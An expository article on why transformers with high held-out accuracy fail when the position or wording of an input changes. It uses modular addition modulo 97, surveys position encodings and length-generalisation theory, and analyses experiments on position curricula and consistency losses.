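# High Held-Out Accuracy Without Invariance: Why Models Fail When Position or Format Changes

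## What held-out accuracy measures and what invariance requires

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's ability to answer correctly on inputs that were absent from its training data. Researchers usually estimate it by setting aside a random part of the data, training the model on the rest and scoring it on the part set aside. This score, called held-out accuracy, is an average over inputs from the same dataset as the training inputs, so it does not test variations that the dataset lacks. A neural network can therefore score very highly and still fail when the same question appears at a different position in the input or is worded differently.

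Addition modulo 97, for example, means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97, so 12 + 90 = 102 gives 5. Suppose a network answers 5 when the text begins with "12+90". If eight characters of filler come before the expression, the correct answer is still 5, but the network may not still give it. In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, Yudin (2026) trained small networks that got 99.0% of such sums right at the start of the text but 0.7% eight characters later, when guessing would get about 1%.

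We can split every input into two parts. The *content* is whatever determines the correct answer, here the pair (12, 90). The *presentation* is everything that can vary without changing the answer, which includes the index at which the expression begins, the filler, the spacing, and the choice between "12+90" and "What is 12 plus 90?". The input is then x = r(c, s), where r renders content c in presentation s. The correct answer y(c) depends only on c, but the network's output f(r(c, s)) can depend on both c and s.

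There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 ordered pairs of integers from 0 to 96. Yudin shuffled them and put 4,704 in the training set and 4,705 in the test set, so each test pair is a new combination of numbers that appear in training. If every expression in both sets starts at index 0, the split varies the pair c and holds the presentation s fixed at s₀. The resulting score, *in-distribution accuracy*, is the share of test pairs for which f(r(c, s₀)) = y(c). Scoring all 4,705 test pairs instead of ten makes this estimate more precise but gives no information about accuracy at index 8, because no expression in either set starts there.

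### Invariance and orbits

A function f is *invariant* under a family of transformations G if f(gx) = f(x) for every g in G and every input x. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard version, in which G is a group. This means that combining any two transformations in G gives a transformation in G, one transformation does nothing, and each has an inverse that undoes it. The *orbit* of x is the set {gx : g in G}, which contains every input the transformations can produce from x. An invariant function is constant on each orbit. For "12+90" in a window of 100 characters, the orbit under shifts has 96 members, one for each starting index from 0 to 95.

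Text fits this definition a little loosely. An expression that starts at index 95 cannot move any further right, and a rewording has no exact inverse, so neither position shifts nor rewordings strictly form a group. The condition f(gx) = f(x) still applies to each change that can be carried out, and the orbit is then the set of versions that the permitted changes can produce. Someone also has to choose the family of changes, because swapping the operands preserves the answer for addition but changes it for subtraction, and a network has no way to determine in advance which changes its users regard as harmless.

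Neither invariance nor accuracy at one position implies the other. The constant function f(x) = 5 is invariant under every transformation, but it is right on only 97 of the 9,409 pairs. A program that takes the characters at indices 0 and 1 as the first number and those at indices 3 and 4 as the second, then adds them correctly, is perfect on two-digit operands at the start of the text. If the problem starts eight characters later, the program reads filler instead. A function that is invariant on an orbit and right on one member of it is right on all of them. Because a function can be invariant and still be wrong, the flip rate, which is the share of items whose prediction changes between presentations, means little without the accuracy.

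Moskalev and colleagues trained image classifiers on rotated pictures and found networks that classified every rotation correctly but used a separate set of features for each orientation. Their outputs agreed less across rotations when the input distribution shifted. Directly penalising differences between the outputs made the networks more consistent, partly by making them less sensitive to any change in the input. This moved them closer to a constant function, and accuracy fell. Equal outputs across an orbit are therefore good evidence of how a model treats the tested inputs, but weaker evidence that it uses one shared procedure for them.

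### How a transformer represents position

Most of the models in this literature are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are single characters in the running example and usually pieces of words in a large language model. Each token starts as a vector, called its embedding. An attention layer then computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for each token. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the new vector for token i is the weighted sum of all the value vectors. Further layers repeat the operation, and the network computes its answer from the final vectors.

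That computation does not use token order, so permuting the input tokens permutes the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. The strings "12+90", "21+90" and "10+29" contain the same five characters, but their answers modulo 97 are 5, 14 and 39. A network that pools such outputs would give all three the same answer. It needs another source of information about position, and how that information is supplied affects what happens when the expression moves.

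**Absolute position embeddings** add a vector to each token according to its index: hᵢ = e(xᵢ) + pᵢ. The digit 1 in "12+90" becomes e(1) + p₀ at the start of the text and e(1) + p₈ after the shift. Because queries and keys are both linear functions of these sums, the first-layer score between two tokens expands into four terms (content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position). Only the content-with-content term is guaranteed to stay the same after the shift. In the learned version, the vectors are rows of a table learned in training, and the architecture does not tie row 8 to row 0. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) notes that untrained positions have no reliable representation. A network trained only on expressions that began at index 0 has therefore had no chance to learn how to interpret a digit at index 8.

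Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sine and cosine functions of the position index. With these functions, the vector k positions ahead is a fixed linear function of the current one, which they hoped would make it easy for the model to learn to attend by relative position. Learned vectors did almost as well in their translation experiments. The fixed functions have the advantage of producing a vector for any index, though the model can't necessarily use that vector.

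**Relative encodings** make the position-dependent part of the score a function of the distance between two tokens. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty proportional to |i − j|. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key through an angle proportional to its index. The dot product of a query rotated by mθ and a key rotated by nθ depends on position only through (n − m)θ. In the example, the plus sign is always two places after the 1, so under either scheme their first-layer score is the same whether the expression begins at index 0 or index 8.

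Relative encodings remove one cause of failure, but they don't make the network invariant. The eight filler characters also receive attention weights, which reduces the weights on the digits, so the network still has to learn to disregard the filler.

The distinction affects how far results carry over to other models. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues call RoPE today's default encoding in *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026). Li's survey of published designs lists learned absolute embeddings for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but RoPE for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 families. Yudin's networks use learned absolute embeddings, and a collapse caused by an untrained row in a position table may not recur in a model without one.

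Leaving out position encoding does not remove the problem in a *causal* transformer, where each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained language models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without encodings. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 13.10 without any encoding and 13.05 with learned absolute embeddings. They also trained a small classifier to predict each token's index from the network's internal vectors. By the middle layers, the classifier did about as well on the model without encodings as on the one with them.

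Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal restriction lets a model infer how many tokens precede each one. This could work if a token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, and the first token carries a recognisable mark. The mark's weight at the nth place is then 1/n. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer of a causal model without position encodings can recover absolute positions, and that later layers can then implement a relative encoding. Training determines which of these a given model learns. Inferring position this way requires the causal restriction, however. When Haviv and colleagues removed position encodings from a model in which every token attends to every other, its perplexity at filling in masked words rose from about 4 to 147.

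### Grokking and the held-out-pairs test

The practice of splitting an operation table at random comes from Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer on part of the table for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, then tested it on the missing entries. With half of the division table in training, the network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 optimisation steps. It showed very little sign of solving the others before step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. They called this delayed improvement on unseen equations *grokking*. Long delays are typical when the training set is barely large enough. With more data, accuracy on the training and unseen equations rises more or less together. For some operations, including x³ + xy² + y, the network only memorised the training equations,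 even with 95% of the table.

*Omnigrok* (2022) later reported a weaker form of the delay for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) returned to addition modulo 97 and concluded that the timing depends more on optimisation and regularisation, above all weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero), than on whether the network is a transformer.

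Success on held-out pairs is a real achievement, because a lookup table of training pairs would have to guess on every unseen pair and would be right about 1% of the time. But addition is symmetric, so a table that also treats 12+90 as 90+12 already covers many "unseen" pairs, about half of them under an even split. An experiment by Manir and Rupa seems to show this effect. Their baseline network trained on a fifth of the pairs, memorised them by step 1,000 and passed 99% on the rest at step 33,000. In between, its test accuracy stayed at about 19.9%, which they describe as near chance, although chance is about 1%. This network first adds the two operands' vectors together, so it cannot distinguish a pair from its reverse, and memorising a fifth of the table would also give it roughly a fifth of the test answers. That probably explains the whole plateau. Yudin's networks scored 96.8% on held-out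 pairs under an even split, far above the half that memorisation and symmetry could account for, so they must have learned something about addition modulo 97.

What the networks learned may still work only at one position. The experiments by Power and colleagues could not test this, because each of the 97 numbers is a single abstract symbol and every equation is a row of five tokens, with the first operand always first and the second always third. When the numbers are written out as characters, a network must also find and read them, but a fixed starting index makes this almost trivial. The second number begins at index 2 or 3, depending on whether the first has one digit or two, and position varies in no other way. The program that reads fixed indices, with a second case for one-digit numbers, would get every held-out pair right.

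*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines *shortcuts* as rules that pass a test drawn like the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from it. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always sit at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to guessing when the shapes can appear anywhere, because it learned to classify by corner. The corner predicts the label, whereas in modular addition the starting index is 0 for all 97 answers and so predicts nothing about the answer. Training still doesn't penalize the network for relying on that index to locate the digits. In both cases, the training data fit both the rule the researcher wanted and a narrower one.

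## Theory of what one format can teach a model

When every training example has the same presentation, the examples cannot determine what a network does with any other presentation. Let f be the function a trained network computes, and suppose all training and test inputs have the form r(c, s₀). Let g be any function that matches f on inputs of this form and returns anything on other inputs. The training loss and held-out score are both computed only on inputs of this form, so f and g have the same loss and the same score, however large the test set.

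Addition modulo 97 has 9,409 input pairs with 97 possible answers each, so there are 97^9409 ways to fill in the answers at index 8 alone. Only one of them is correct for every pair, and their average accuracy is 1/97, or about 1%. Training doesn't select among these functions at random. The architecture makes some of them easy to represent and others impossible, while the initial parameters, the optimiser and weight decay favour some of those that remain. These influences alone determine which function the network learns, because the training examples don't constrain the answers at index 8.

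D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many predictors with similar held-out performance. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the best predictor for the training data has to use a misleading feature. For example, a skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, which improved its predictions in the training data. In an underspecified problem, a predictor with the desired behaviour would score just as well, but the procedure may return a different one. They describe the cause as a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference meaning that some relevant combinations have no chance of appearing in the data. A sum at index 8 is such a combination if every example starts at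 index 0.

They test for underspecification by retraining with a different random seed and checking whether behaviour on new kinds of input varies while held-out performance stays the same. They found this variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. But the test can miss cases. If the architecture favours reading digits from fixed indices, every seed may produce the same failure, even though a network that works everywhere would also fit the data.

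### What two accuracies imply about invariance

Measuring accuracy on a second presentation narrows the possibilities considerably. Each content has one right answer. Let a₀ and a₁ be a network's accuracies on the same contents in presentations s₀ and s₁, and let d be the share of contents for which its two answers differ.

If the network is right in one presentation and wrong in the other, its answers differ. The share that is right in s₀ and wrong in s₁ is at least a₀ − a₁, and the same holds with the two swapped, so d ≥ |a₀ − a₁|. If the answers differ, they can't both be right, so at least one is an error. The share of contents with an error somewhere is at most the sum of the two error rates. Together,

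|a₀ − a₁| ≤ d ≤ (1 − a₀) + (1 − a₁),

where d also cannot exceed 1.

If a network gets 990 of 1,000 sums right at index 0 and 970 right at index 8, at least 20 of its answers must change between the two indices. As many as 40 change if the 10 errors at index 0 and the 30 at index 8 fall on different sums. With 500 right at each index, anywhere from 0 to 1,000 answers could change, so we can't infer invariance from equal accuracies in the middle of the range. If Yudin's accuracies of 99.0% and 0.7% came from the same sums, at least 98.3% of the answers changed.

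A network that is highly accurate in both presentations must therefore be nearly invariant between them. High accuracy in only one doesn't guarantee this, because a₁ could be anything, and so d could be anything from 0 to 1. The guarantee also weakens as the number of presentations grows. If a network is 99% accurate at each of 96 starting positions, and its errors at different positions fall on different sums, then its answer changes somewhere in the orbit for 96% of the sums.

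Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) reach a related result in *SIFT* for classifiers that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it got its answer. Such a classifier compares a score with a threshold, so a harmless edit that shifts the score flips the verdict for cases close enough to the threshold. Overall accuracy doesn't determine how many cases are that close. If the distances from the threshold follow a bell curve and the edit shifts the score by half a standard deviation, at least about 19% of verdicts flip. They describe the flip rate as independent of accuracy on the original distribution. This is compatible with the bounds above only because accuracy on the edited cases can fall. A classifier that is right on 99% of the originals and flips on 19% can be right on at most 82% of the edited copies.

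### Position vectors that training never reaches

With learned absolute embeddings, we can trace the failure to particular parameters. The network receives x_i = W[w_i] + P[i] at index i, where W is the table of token vectors and P is the table of position vectors. An optimisation step changes P[i] according to the gradient of the loss with respect to x_i, summed over the examples in the batch. Sums of two two-digit numbers, such as "12+90", fit within indices 0 to 4 if they start at 0. How training changes row 8 of P depends on what the examples have at index 8.

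If index 8 is empty, or holds padding that the network masks out, the loss does not depend on x_8. Row 8 keeps its random initial values, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay. If unmasked filler occupies index 8, the row receives updates, but only as part of the sum W[filler] + P[8], and training might well make that sum easy to ignore. In both cases P[8] was never added to a digit's embedding, so training never adjusted it to work with one. Moving the expression to index 8 produces the vector W[1] + P[8], which the later parts of the network never received during training.

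Suppose an attention head finds the first digit of the sum by giving a high score to any token whose vector contains P[0]. After the shift, P[0] accompanies filler, so the head attends to the filler instead. Even a one-character shift can cause errors. When "12+90" starts at index 1, the plus sign is paired with P[3], which in training accompanies digits but never a plus sign, and the final 0 is paired with P[5], which in training accompanies no part of any sum.

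A network with a position table P can still be invariant if the rows of P satisfy two conditions. Let M be the product of the matrices that turn two vectors into an attention score, so that the position part of the score is P[i]ᵀ M P[j]. This part must equal P[i+Δ]ᵀ M P[j+Δ] for every relevant shift Δ, and the terms that combine a position with a token must not change with the index. Training on examples that all start at index 0 does not push the network towards either condition.

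### Why distance does not cover layout

Relative encodings build these conditions into the architecture. If the places before the expression are empty, shifting the expression doesn't change the model's answer, even before training. Filler in those places would receive attention too, so the result might change. No position vector enters the first layer, so each token starts with the same vector wherever the expression begins. The attention scores depend on those vectors and on the distances between tokens, which the shift doesn't change, so the first layer's outputs are also the same. The same reasoning applies to every later layer.

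Changing the layout changes the distances between digits. The tens digits, 1 and 9, are three characters apart in "12+90", five apart in "12 + 90", four apart in "012+090" and eight apart in "12 plus 90". A network trained only on the first layout has never had to combine tens digits at the other distances, so the gap in the data reappears, this time in distances instead of indices. The last layout also replaces the plus sign with four letters, and no position encoding makes a network treat those letters as a plus sign.

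Yudin tried an ALiBi-style encoding, but the network failed to learn the task at all. He suggests that his other networks were robust because he trained them explicitly for invariance, since removing the absolute position signal didn't make them robust. The failed run is weak evidence about relative encodings, because it doesn't show whether a network that had learned to add at index 0 with such an encoding could also add at index 8.

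### What the theory of length generalisation assumes

The most developed theory in this area concerns *length generalisation*, the ability to answer correctly on inputs longer than any in training. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) study causal transformers with learned absolute embeddings or no position encoding. They ask which functions an idealised learner would get right at every length after seeing only shorter inputs.

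For each context window size n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner is given the target function's outputs on every input of length up to n/2. It then picks a transformer with window n that reproduces all of those outputs and comes close to minimising a complexity penalty. The penalty increases with depth, the number of attention heads, numerical precision and the size of the parameters. It also increases with attention between distant positions.

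Huang and colleagues define a *limit transformer*, a mathematical object that nobody trains, to describe what this learner can find. It has an unlimited context window and finite precision, and each attention score includes an extra term φ(j, i) that depends on the two positions. A limit transformer is *periodic* if its position vectors repeat after a fixed number of places. It is *local* if φ is translation-invariant, so that φ(j, i) = φ(j + τ, i + τ) for every shift τ, and is zero when the two positions are more than some fixed distance apart.

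Their main theorem is that a periodic and local limit transformer can compute the target function if and only if the learner succeeds with bounded complexity. The learner succeeds if, beyond some length N₀, every transformer it picks is correct on its whole window, including the half absent from training. The bound on complexity leaves only finitely many possible underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, and the learner rules it out once the training inputs are long enough to include that mistake.

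Limit transformers are awkward to reason about, so Huang and colleagues also use C-RASP, a small programming language whose central operation counts the earlier positions that satisfy a condition. A program can decide whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both and comparing. To find the substring "ab", it counts the b's that immediately follow an a and checks that there is at least one. Every C-RASP program that uses only periodic and local position information has a matching limit transformer, so the guarantee covers it. No such program can decide whether the number of a's is even, a task called parity. Copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of arbitrary length are also beyond periodic and local limit transformers. In such a transformer, the amount of information that can pass from the first half of an input of length 2N to the second is only proportional to log N, far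 less than copying the first half would need.

They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. Of 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise), 13 had a program of this kind, and they proved that the other four had none. The networks generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four, as the theory predicted, even though it assumes an idealised learner.

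The theory assumes invariance to position shifts, though. An input of length k may occupy rows 1 + o to k + o, and Huang and colleagues require the transformer to be correct for every offset o. They also restrict the learner to transformers whose position products satisfy the equation given earlier for P[i] and P[j]. As they note, this is stronger than requiring equal outputs, since the internal computation must also be the same at every offset. Without the restriction, the learner could fit all the short inputs at one offset and do anything at another. In the experiments, they gave each input a random offset, so training covered the shifts as well. Their theorem therefore doesn't predict that a network trained only at index 0 will work at index 8.

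In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) extend the same device from positions to names. They study whether a transformer can check plans that are longer and mention more objects than the training plans. The interaction between two object symbols can depend only on the difference between their index numbers, so the learner can't rely on which particular object a symbol stands for. This is again a condition on the class of models the learner chooses from.

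### Limits found in 2026

The guarantee from Huang and colleagues holds beyond some length N₀, but their theorem doesn't give its value. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from a limit on the size of the C-RASP program, even for programs that nest their counting only two levels deep. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether two programs accept the same strings, and therefore whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can do. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, however, training strings of a length exponential in the program's size are enough, although some programs need strings that long.

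*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives a bound on error at longer lengths that depends on both the number and the length of the training strings, for fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. With N random strings of length up to K, the bound is proportional to 1/(N × a(K)), where a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with success probability 1/s. Here s is the number of symbols in the alphabet, and C is a threshold length that depends on the models and the alphabet.

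When K is below C, a(K) is zero and no number of strings gives a guarantee, because some competing behaviours are identical on strings that short. When K equals C, a(K) is s^(−C). With two symbols and C = 20, the guarantee requires about a million times as many strings as it would if a(K) were close to 1. Length matters here in the same way as presentation does in modular addition, because more examples of the kinds already covered cannot replace a missing kind.

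Some results also conflict with simply treating C-RASP as the boundary of what transformers learn. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider parity restricted to strings with at most k a's. A C-RASP program exists for every k, so the theory predicts eventual success, but transformers fail to generalise at values such as k = 50. The paper shows that for C-RASP programs that do not subtract counts, or do not nest them, a number of training strings exponential in the program's size is enough. Restricted parity has a program without subtraction whose size is polynomial in k, so the sufficient number is exponential in k. A polynomial number is enough for checking that a string has more than k a's, and transformers generalised much better on such tasks in the paper's experiments. This is a plausible explanation of the failures, but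 not a proof, because a network may need far fewer examples than the number shown to be sufficient.

The choice of format matters more when a model writes out intermediate steps. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) show that if those steps use a fixed alphabet, there is no guarantee of length generalisation for problems outside TC⁰, a class of problems that shallow parallel circuits can solve. They expect the same limit for RoPE and ALiBi. The limit disappears if the steps use a growing supply of marker symbols to label places, and record each change of value instead of only the new value. The format can therefore determine whether a transformer is guaranteed to be able to learn the solution to the same problem from short examples.

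### Symmetries of arithmetic

Whether an encoding helps also depends on the operation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, start from the fact that column addition uses the same rule in every column: add the two digits and the carry, write down the last digit of the result and pass on the new carry. Moving both operands one column to the left therefore moves the sum with them. A model with a relative encoding can share the rule across columns, whereas a model with an absolute encoding has to learn it separately for each.

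They predict that a network with absolute embeddings, trained on numbers of up to n digits, learns to add the last n digits of each operand and ignore the rest. With n = 4, it would answer 91234 + 15678 with 6912 instead of 106912. Their trained networks did behave this way. They had padded the operands with zeros, so during training the position embeddings for columns beyond the fourth appeared only with the digit 0.

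The theory predicts that a model with a relative encoding will succeed on longer numbers except when a carry travels too far. A carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which has probability 1/10 for random digits. The failure requires n − 1 such columns in a row, so its probability is below 1/10^(n−1), or one in a thousand for n = 4.

In multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on many pairs of operand digits, and the number of pairs grows with operand length. Shifting both operands one column to the left shifts the product two columns. No fixed rule about nearby digits works for every column, and Xu and colleagues expect relative encodings to help little with longer operands.

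Their modular addition results test the truncation account more sharply. A sum modulo 100 depends only on the last two digits of each operand, so a network that reads only the last four digits can still answer correctly. Modulo 101, every digit matters, and a network that truncates long operands should be right only by coincidence. For modulus p, its expected accuracy is gcd(p, 10ⁿ)/p, where gcd is the greatest common divisor and n is the number of digits the network keeps. The table gives accuracies for networks that Xu and colleagues trained on four-digit sums using learned absolute embeddings.

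| Modulus | 4 digits | 5 digits | 9 digits | Predicted for long operands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 99.3% | 91.4% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.99% |
| 150 | 100% | 33.2% | 33.7% | 33.3% |
| 151 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.66% |

The zero accuracy for modulus 101 at five digits also follows from the theory. Dividing 10,000 by 101 leaves a remainder of 1, so dropping the fifth digits changes the answer by their sum. That sum lies between 1 and 18, so it is never a multiple of 101 and every answer is wrong. With longer operands, the error takes many more values and is a multiple of 101 about 1% of the time, so about 1% of answers are correct. A network that computes a definite but wrong function can therefore have accuracy close to chance, and Yudin's 0.7% at index 8 need not mean that his networks were guessing.

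The case for relative encodings is weaker. Xu and colleagues give informal proofs that assume unlimited training, and here they rely on other researchers' experiments. In one of these, networks trained on five-digit addition also worked on operands of up to 20 digits. The proof also assumes that the network can identify which digits share a column. In plain text, matching digits in two n-digit operands are n + 1 characters apart, so the distance is 3 for two-digit numbers and 21 for 20-digit ones. A network given only distances would have to learn a new one for each length, unless padding keeps the width fixed or the encoding numbers the digits by column, as some encodings built for arithmetic do. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues place addition outside the class of tasks their guarantee covers, while Xu and colleagues predict success. The two results also use different standards,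 since Huang and colleagues require correct answers at every length and Xu and colleagues allow rare failures.

### Whether any learner could know

If every training expression starts at index 0, a model cannot learn from the examples alone whether position matters. Suppose the right answer in a second task is the sum of the two numbers and the starting index, modulo 97. At index 0, its training set is identical to that of ordinary modular addition. At index 8, each answer in the second task should be 8 higher, so a network that ignores position is right on the first task and wrong on every example of the second. No procedure that learns only from these examples can succeed on both tasks, so something else has to indicate that position is irrelevant.

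The objection is correct, but it implies that held-out accuracy at index 0 is no evidence about index 8, since the same score is compatible with both tasks. It doesn't imply that all learners are equally likely to fail. Henry and colleagues model which functions an optimiser tends to find with a procedure called Guess & Check, which draws random parameter settings until one fits the training data. It is more likely to find functions that many settings produce. Their models have no position table, but the idea also applies to models that do. If index 8 is empty in training, row 8 of the table has no effect on the fit, so it is still random in the accepted setting. A relative encoding has no such row, and every setting that fits the sums at index 0 also fits them after a pure shift. "Ignore the position" is a simple rule to state for both architectures, but it is the usual outcome only with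 the relative encoding.

The people who build a model usually know which changes are harmless, and they can build that knowledge into the architecture or include training examples presented in several ways. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that imposing such requirements need not reduce held-out performance. The objection also has less force for large language models, because their training text contains sums and questions in many positions and wordings. If one of these models changes its answer when a familiar question is moved or reworded, a lack of varied examples is a much less complete explanation.

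## Modular addition moved along the input

Theory does not settle what a network will do at starting indices absent from its training examples. Yudin measured this for addition modulo 97, using a transformer with two layers, four attention heads per layer and 128-dimensional vectors. The network reads up to 100 characters and has a learned table of absolute position embeddings. An extra token at the front, CLS, gathers information from the characters, and a linear classifier maps its final vector to one of the 97 answers. The network does not write out its answer in digits, so its errors come from reading the expression or from adding the numbers.

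The baseline network trained on one short, fixed format with no filler. It ran for 5,000 steps of 256 examples, or about 272 passes through the 4,704 training pairs. Yudin repeated each experiment with three random seeds, which also changed the split, and scored the networks in four ways:

- Evaluation A uses 400 held-out pairs, written in a format that suits each network's own training.
- Evaluation B uses 100 random pairs at each of seven starting indices (0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 48 and 64), with filler text before the expression to move it.
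- Evaluation C0 uses 200 questions and commands whose wording is absent from training, with filler to vary the starting index.
- Evaluation C1 is the same as C0 except that special tokens mark where the expression begins and ends. It applies only to networks trained with those markers.

The table gives average accuracies in per cent. The column for indices 16 to 64 gives the mean accuracy over the five indices tested in that range.

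| Network | A | B, index 0 | B, index 8 | B, indices 16 to 64 | B, all seven | C0 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.8 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 14.9 | 1.2 | – |
| Position training | 96.5 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 97.7 | 71.7 | 60.3 | – |
| All repairs | 96.0 | 5.0 | 22.3 | 97.7 | 73.7 | 80.5 | 94.5 |
| All repairs, with ALiBi | 21.4 | 32.0 | 30.7 | 35.5 | 34.3 | 15.5 | 34.5 |

### Accuracy at each position

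The baseline's 14.9% on evaluation B comes almost entirely from index 0, where it solves 99.0% of the sums. At each of the other six indices, it solves between 0.3% and 1.3%. Over the three seeds, it solves 16 of the 1,800 shifted sums, while guessing would solve 18 or 19. A network that was always right at index 0 and guessed elsewhere would average (100 + 6 × 1.03)/7 = 15.2%. The average therefore depends mostly on which indices are in the test. With only indices 0 and 64, the same baseline would have scored 50%.

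The failure probably extends to sums from the training set. Yudin describes the pairs in evaluation B as random and doesn't restrict them to held-out pairs, so about half were presumably training pairs. Each of those had appeared about 272 times in training, but the baseline still could not answer them when they appeared eight characters later in the input.

The position-trained network's 71.7% average also combines two very different results. Its training expressions began at indices 10 to 70, and it scores between 97.0% and 98.3% at the five tested indices in that range. At index 0, the only index where the baseline works, it scores 5.7%. A network with perfect accuracy inside the range and chance accuracy outside it would also average 71.7%.

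The scores outside the range are low but above chance. When "12+90" starts at index 8, the second number occupies indices 11 and 12, where digits appeared in training, so the network may read part of the expression correctly. This overlap can't explain the 5.7% at index 0, because an expression starting there lies entirely outside the trained range.

### What the repairs added

Yudin combined four changes to the training. One, a *position curriculum*, puts filler before the expression so that its first digit lands at a random index. That index is between 10 and 30 for the first third of training, 10 and 50 for the second, and 10 and 70 for the last.

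Each pair also appears in four variants, which share an answer but differ in position or wording. For each variant, the network produces 97 scores, one per possible answer, before it turns them into probabilities. The *consistency loss* is the mean squared difference between two variants' scores, averaged over the six combinations of variants. The full training loss is L = L_CE + λL_cons, where L_CE penalises wrong answers, L_cons is the consistency loss and λ is 1. A network that gave every input the same scores would have zero consistency loss, but L_CE would penalise its wrong answers.

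The other two changes concern wording and boundaries. About 40% of the training texts use filler, 40% use natural language and 20% use both. Two special tokens mark the boundaries, one just before the expression and one just after it, making the digits easier for the network to find.

The experiments do not separate all four changes. Position training combines the curriculum, the four variants and the consistency loss, so we can't tell whether the network would have done as well without the consistency loss. The full set of repairs then adds the templates and the markers together. On evaluation B, this second step has almost no effect inside the trained range, where both networks average 97.7%. The rise from 71.7% to 73.7% comes entirely from index 8, where accuracy goes from 8.0% to 22.3%.

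The effect on new wording is larger, but position training accounts for most of it. The network trained on varied positions never saw natural-language templates in training, yet it scored 60.3% on evaluation C0, against the baseline's 1.2%. C0 also changes the expression's position, so the baseline would probably have failed most of it even with familiar words. Yudin concludes that robustness to templates improves substantially only when training includes varied templates, but his figures support only the weaker conclusion that templates and markers together added another 20 points.

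The fully repaired network scores 94.5% on new templates with markers and 80.5% without them, so it partly relies on the markers, which ordinary text lacks. To add them, a user or another program must already know where the expression is.

### Invariance or wider coverage

Neither repaired network is invariant across its whole window. If the 97.0% at index 16 and the 8.0% at index 8 applied to the same sums, at least 89% of the answers would change between those positions. Yudin treats the low scores at 0 and 8 as expected, since he deliberately left both indices out of the curriculum. That is fair, but the repairs only moved and widened the range of usable positions, and accuracy still depends on position. He tested no index above 70 and none between 8 and 16, so the data don't show how sharply accuracy falls at either edge of the range.

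Inside the range, the network seems to use something more general than a separate solution for each position. Yudin found that the position-trained network answered all four variants correctly for 94.2% of pairs. If each variant were right 96.5% of the time and errors were independent, the figure would be about 87%. The errors therefore seem to fall mostly on particular pairs of numbers, however they are presented.

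The amount of training at each position suggests the same thing. Expressions could start at index 64 only in the last third of training. If the starting index was uniform between 10 and 70, and each of the 256 pairs in a batch had four variants, each training pair appeared at index 64 about six times. The network still scored 97.7% there. It probably learned addition once and then only had to learn to read digits at the new positions. This would also explain why it fails at index 0, where it never practiced reading them. Yudin did not examine the network's internals, so this is a guess.

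In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) found a similar limit in a different task. They trained networks to copy ten random tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. Accuracy was high for those delays but fell outside that range, whether the network used RoPE, ALiBi or no position encoding. RoPE did worst and no encoding did best. The input window always held 256 tokens, and random tokens also filled the delay during training, so untrained position vectors and unfamiliar filler can't explain the decline.

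They also trained networks on delays from 0 to a maximum that they varied between 5 and 50. A wider range gave more correct copies at longer delays, but the gain grew more slowly than the range. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) similarly reports that training with shifted contexts does not guarantee success on longer numbers.

There is a good argument that varied positions can do more than extend coverage. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences in which a trigger token appears twice and the network must repeat whatever followed it the first time. Within each training sequence, the same number of irrelevant tokens, ℓ, comes before each trigger. A network can therefore find the answer either by searching for the earlier trigger, a mechanism called an *induction head*, or by calculating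 the answer's position from the length of the sequence. The positional method fails when the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger differs from the number before the second.

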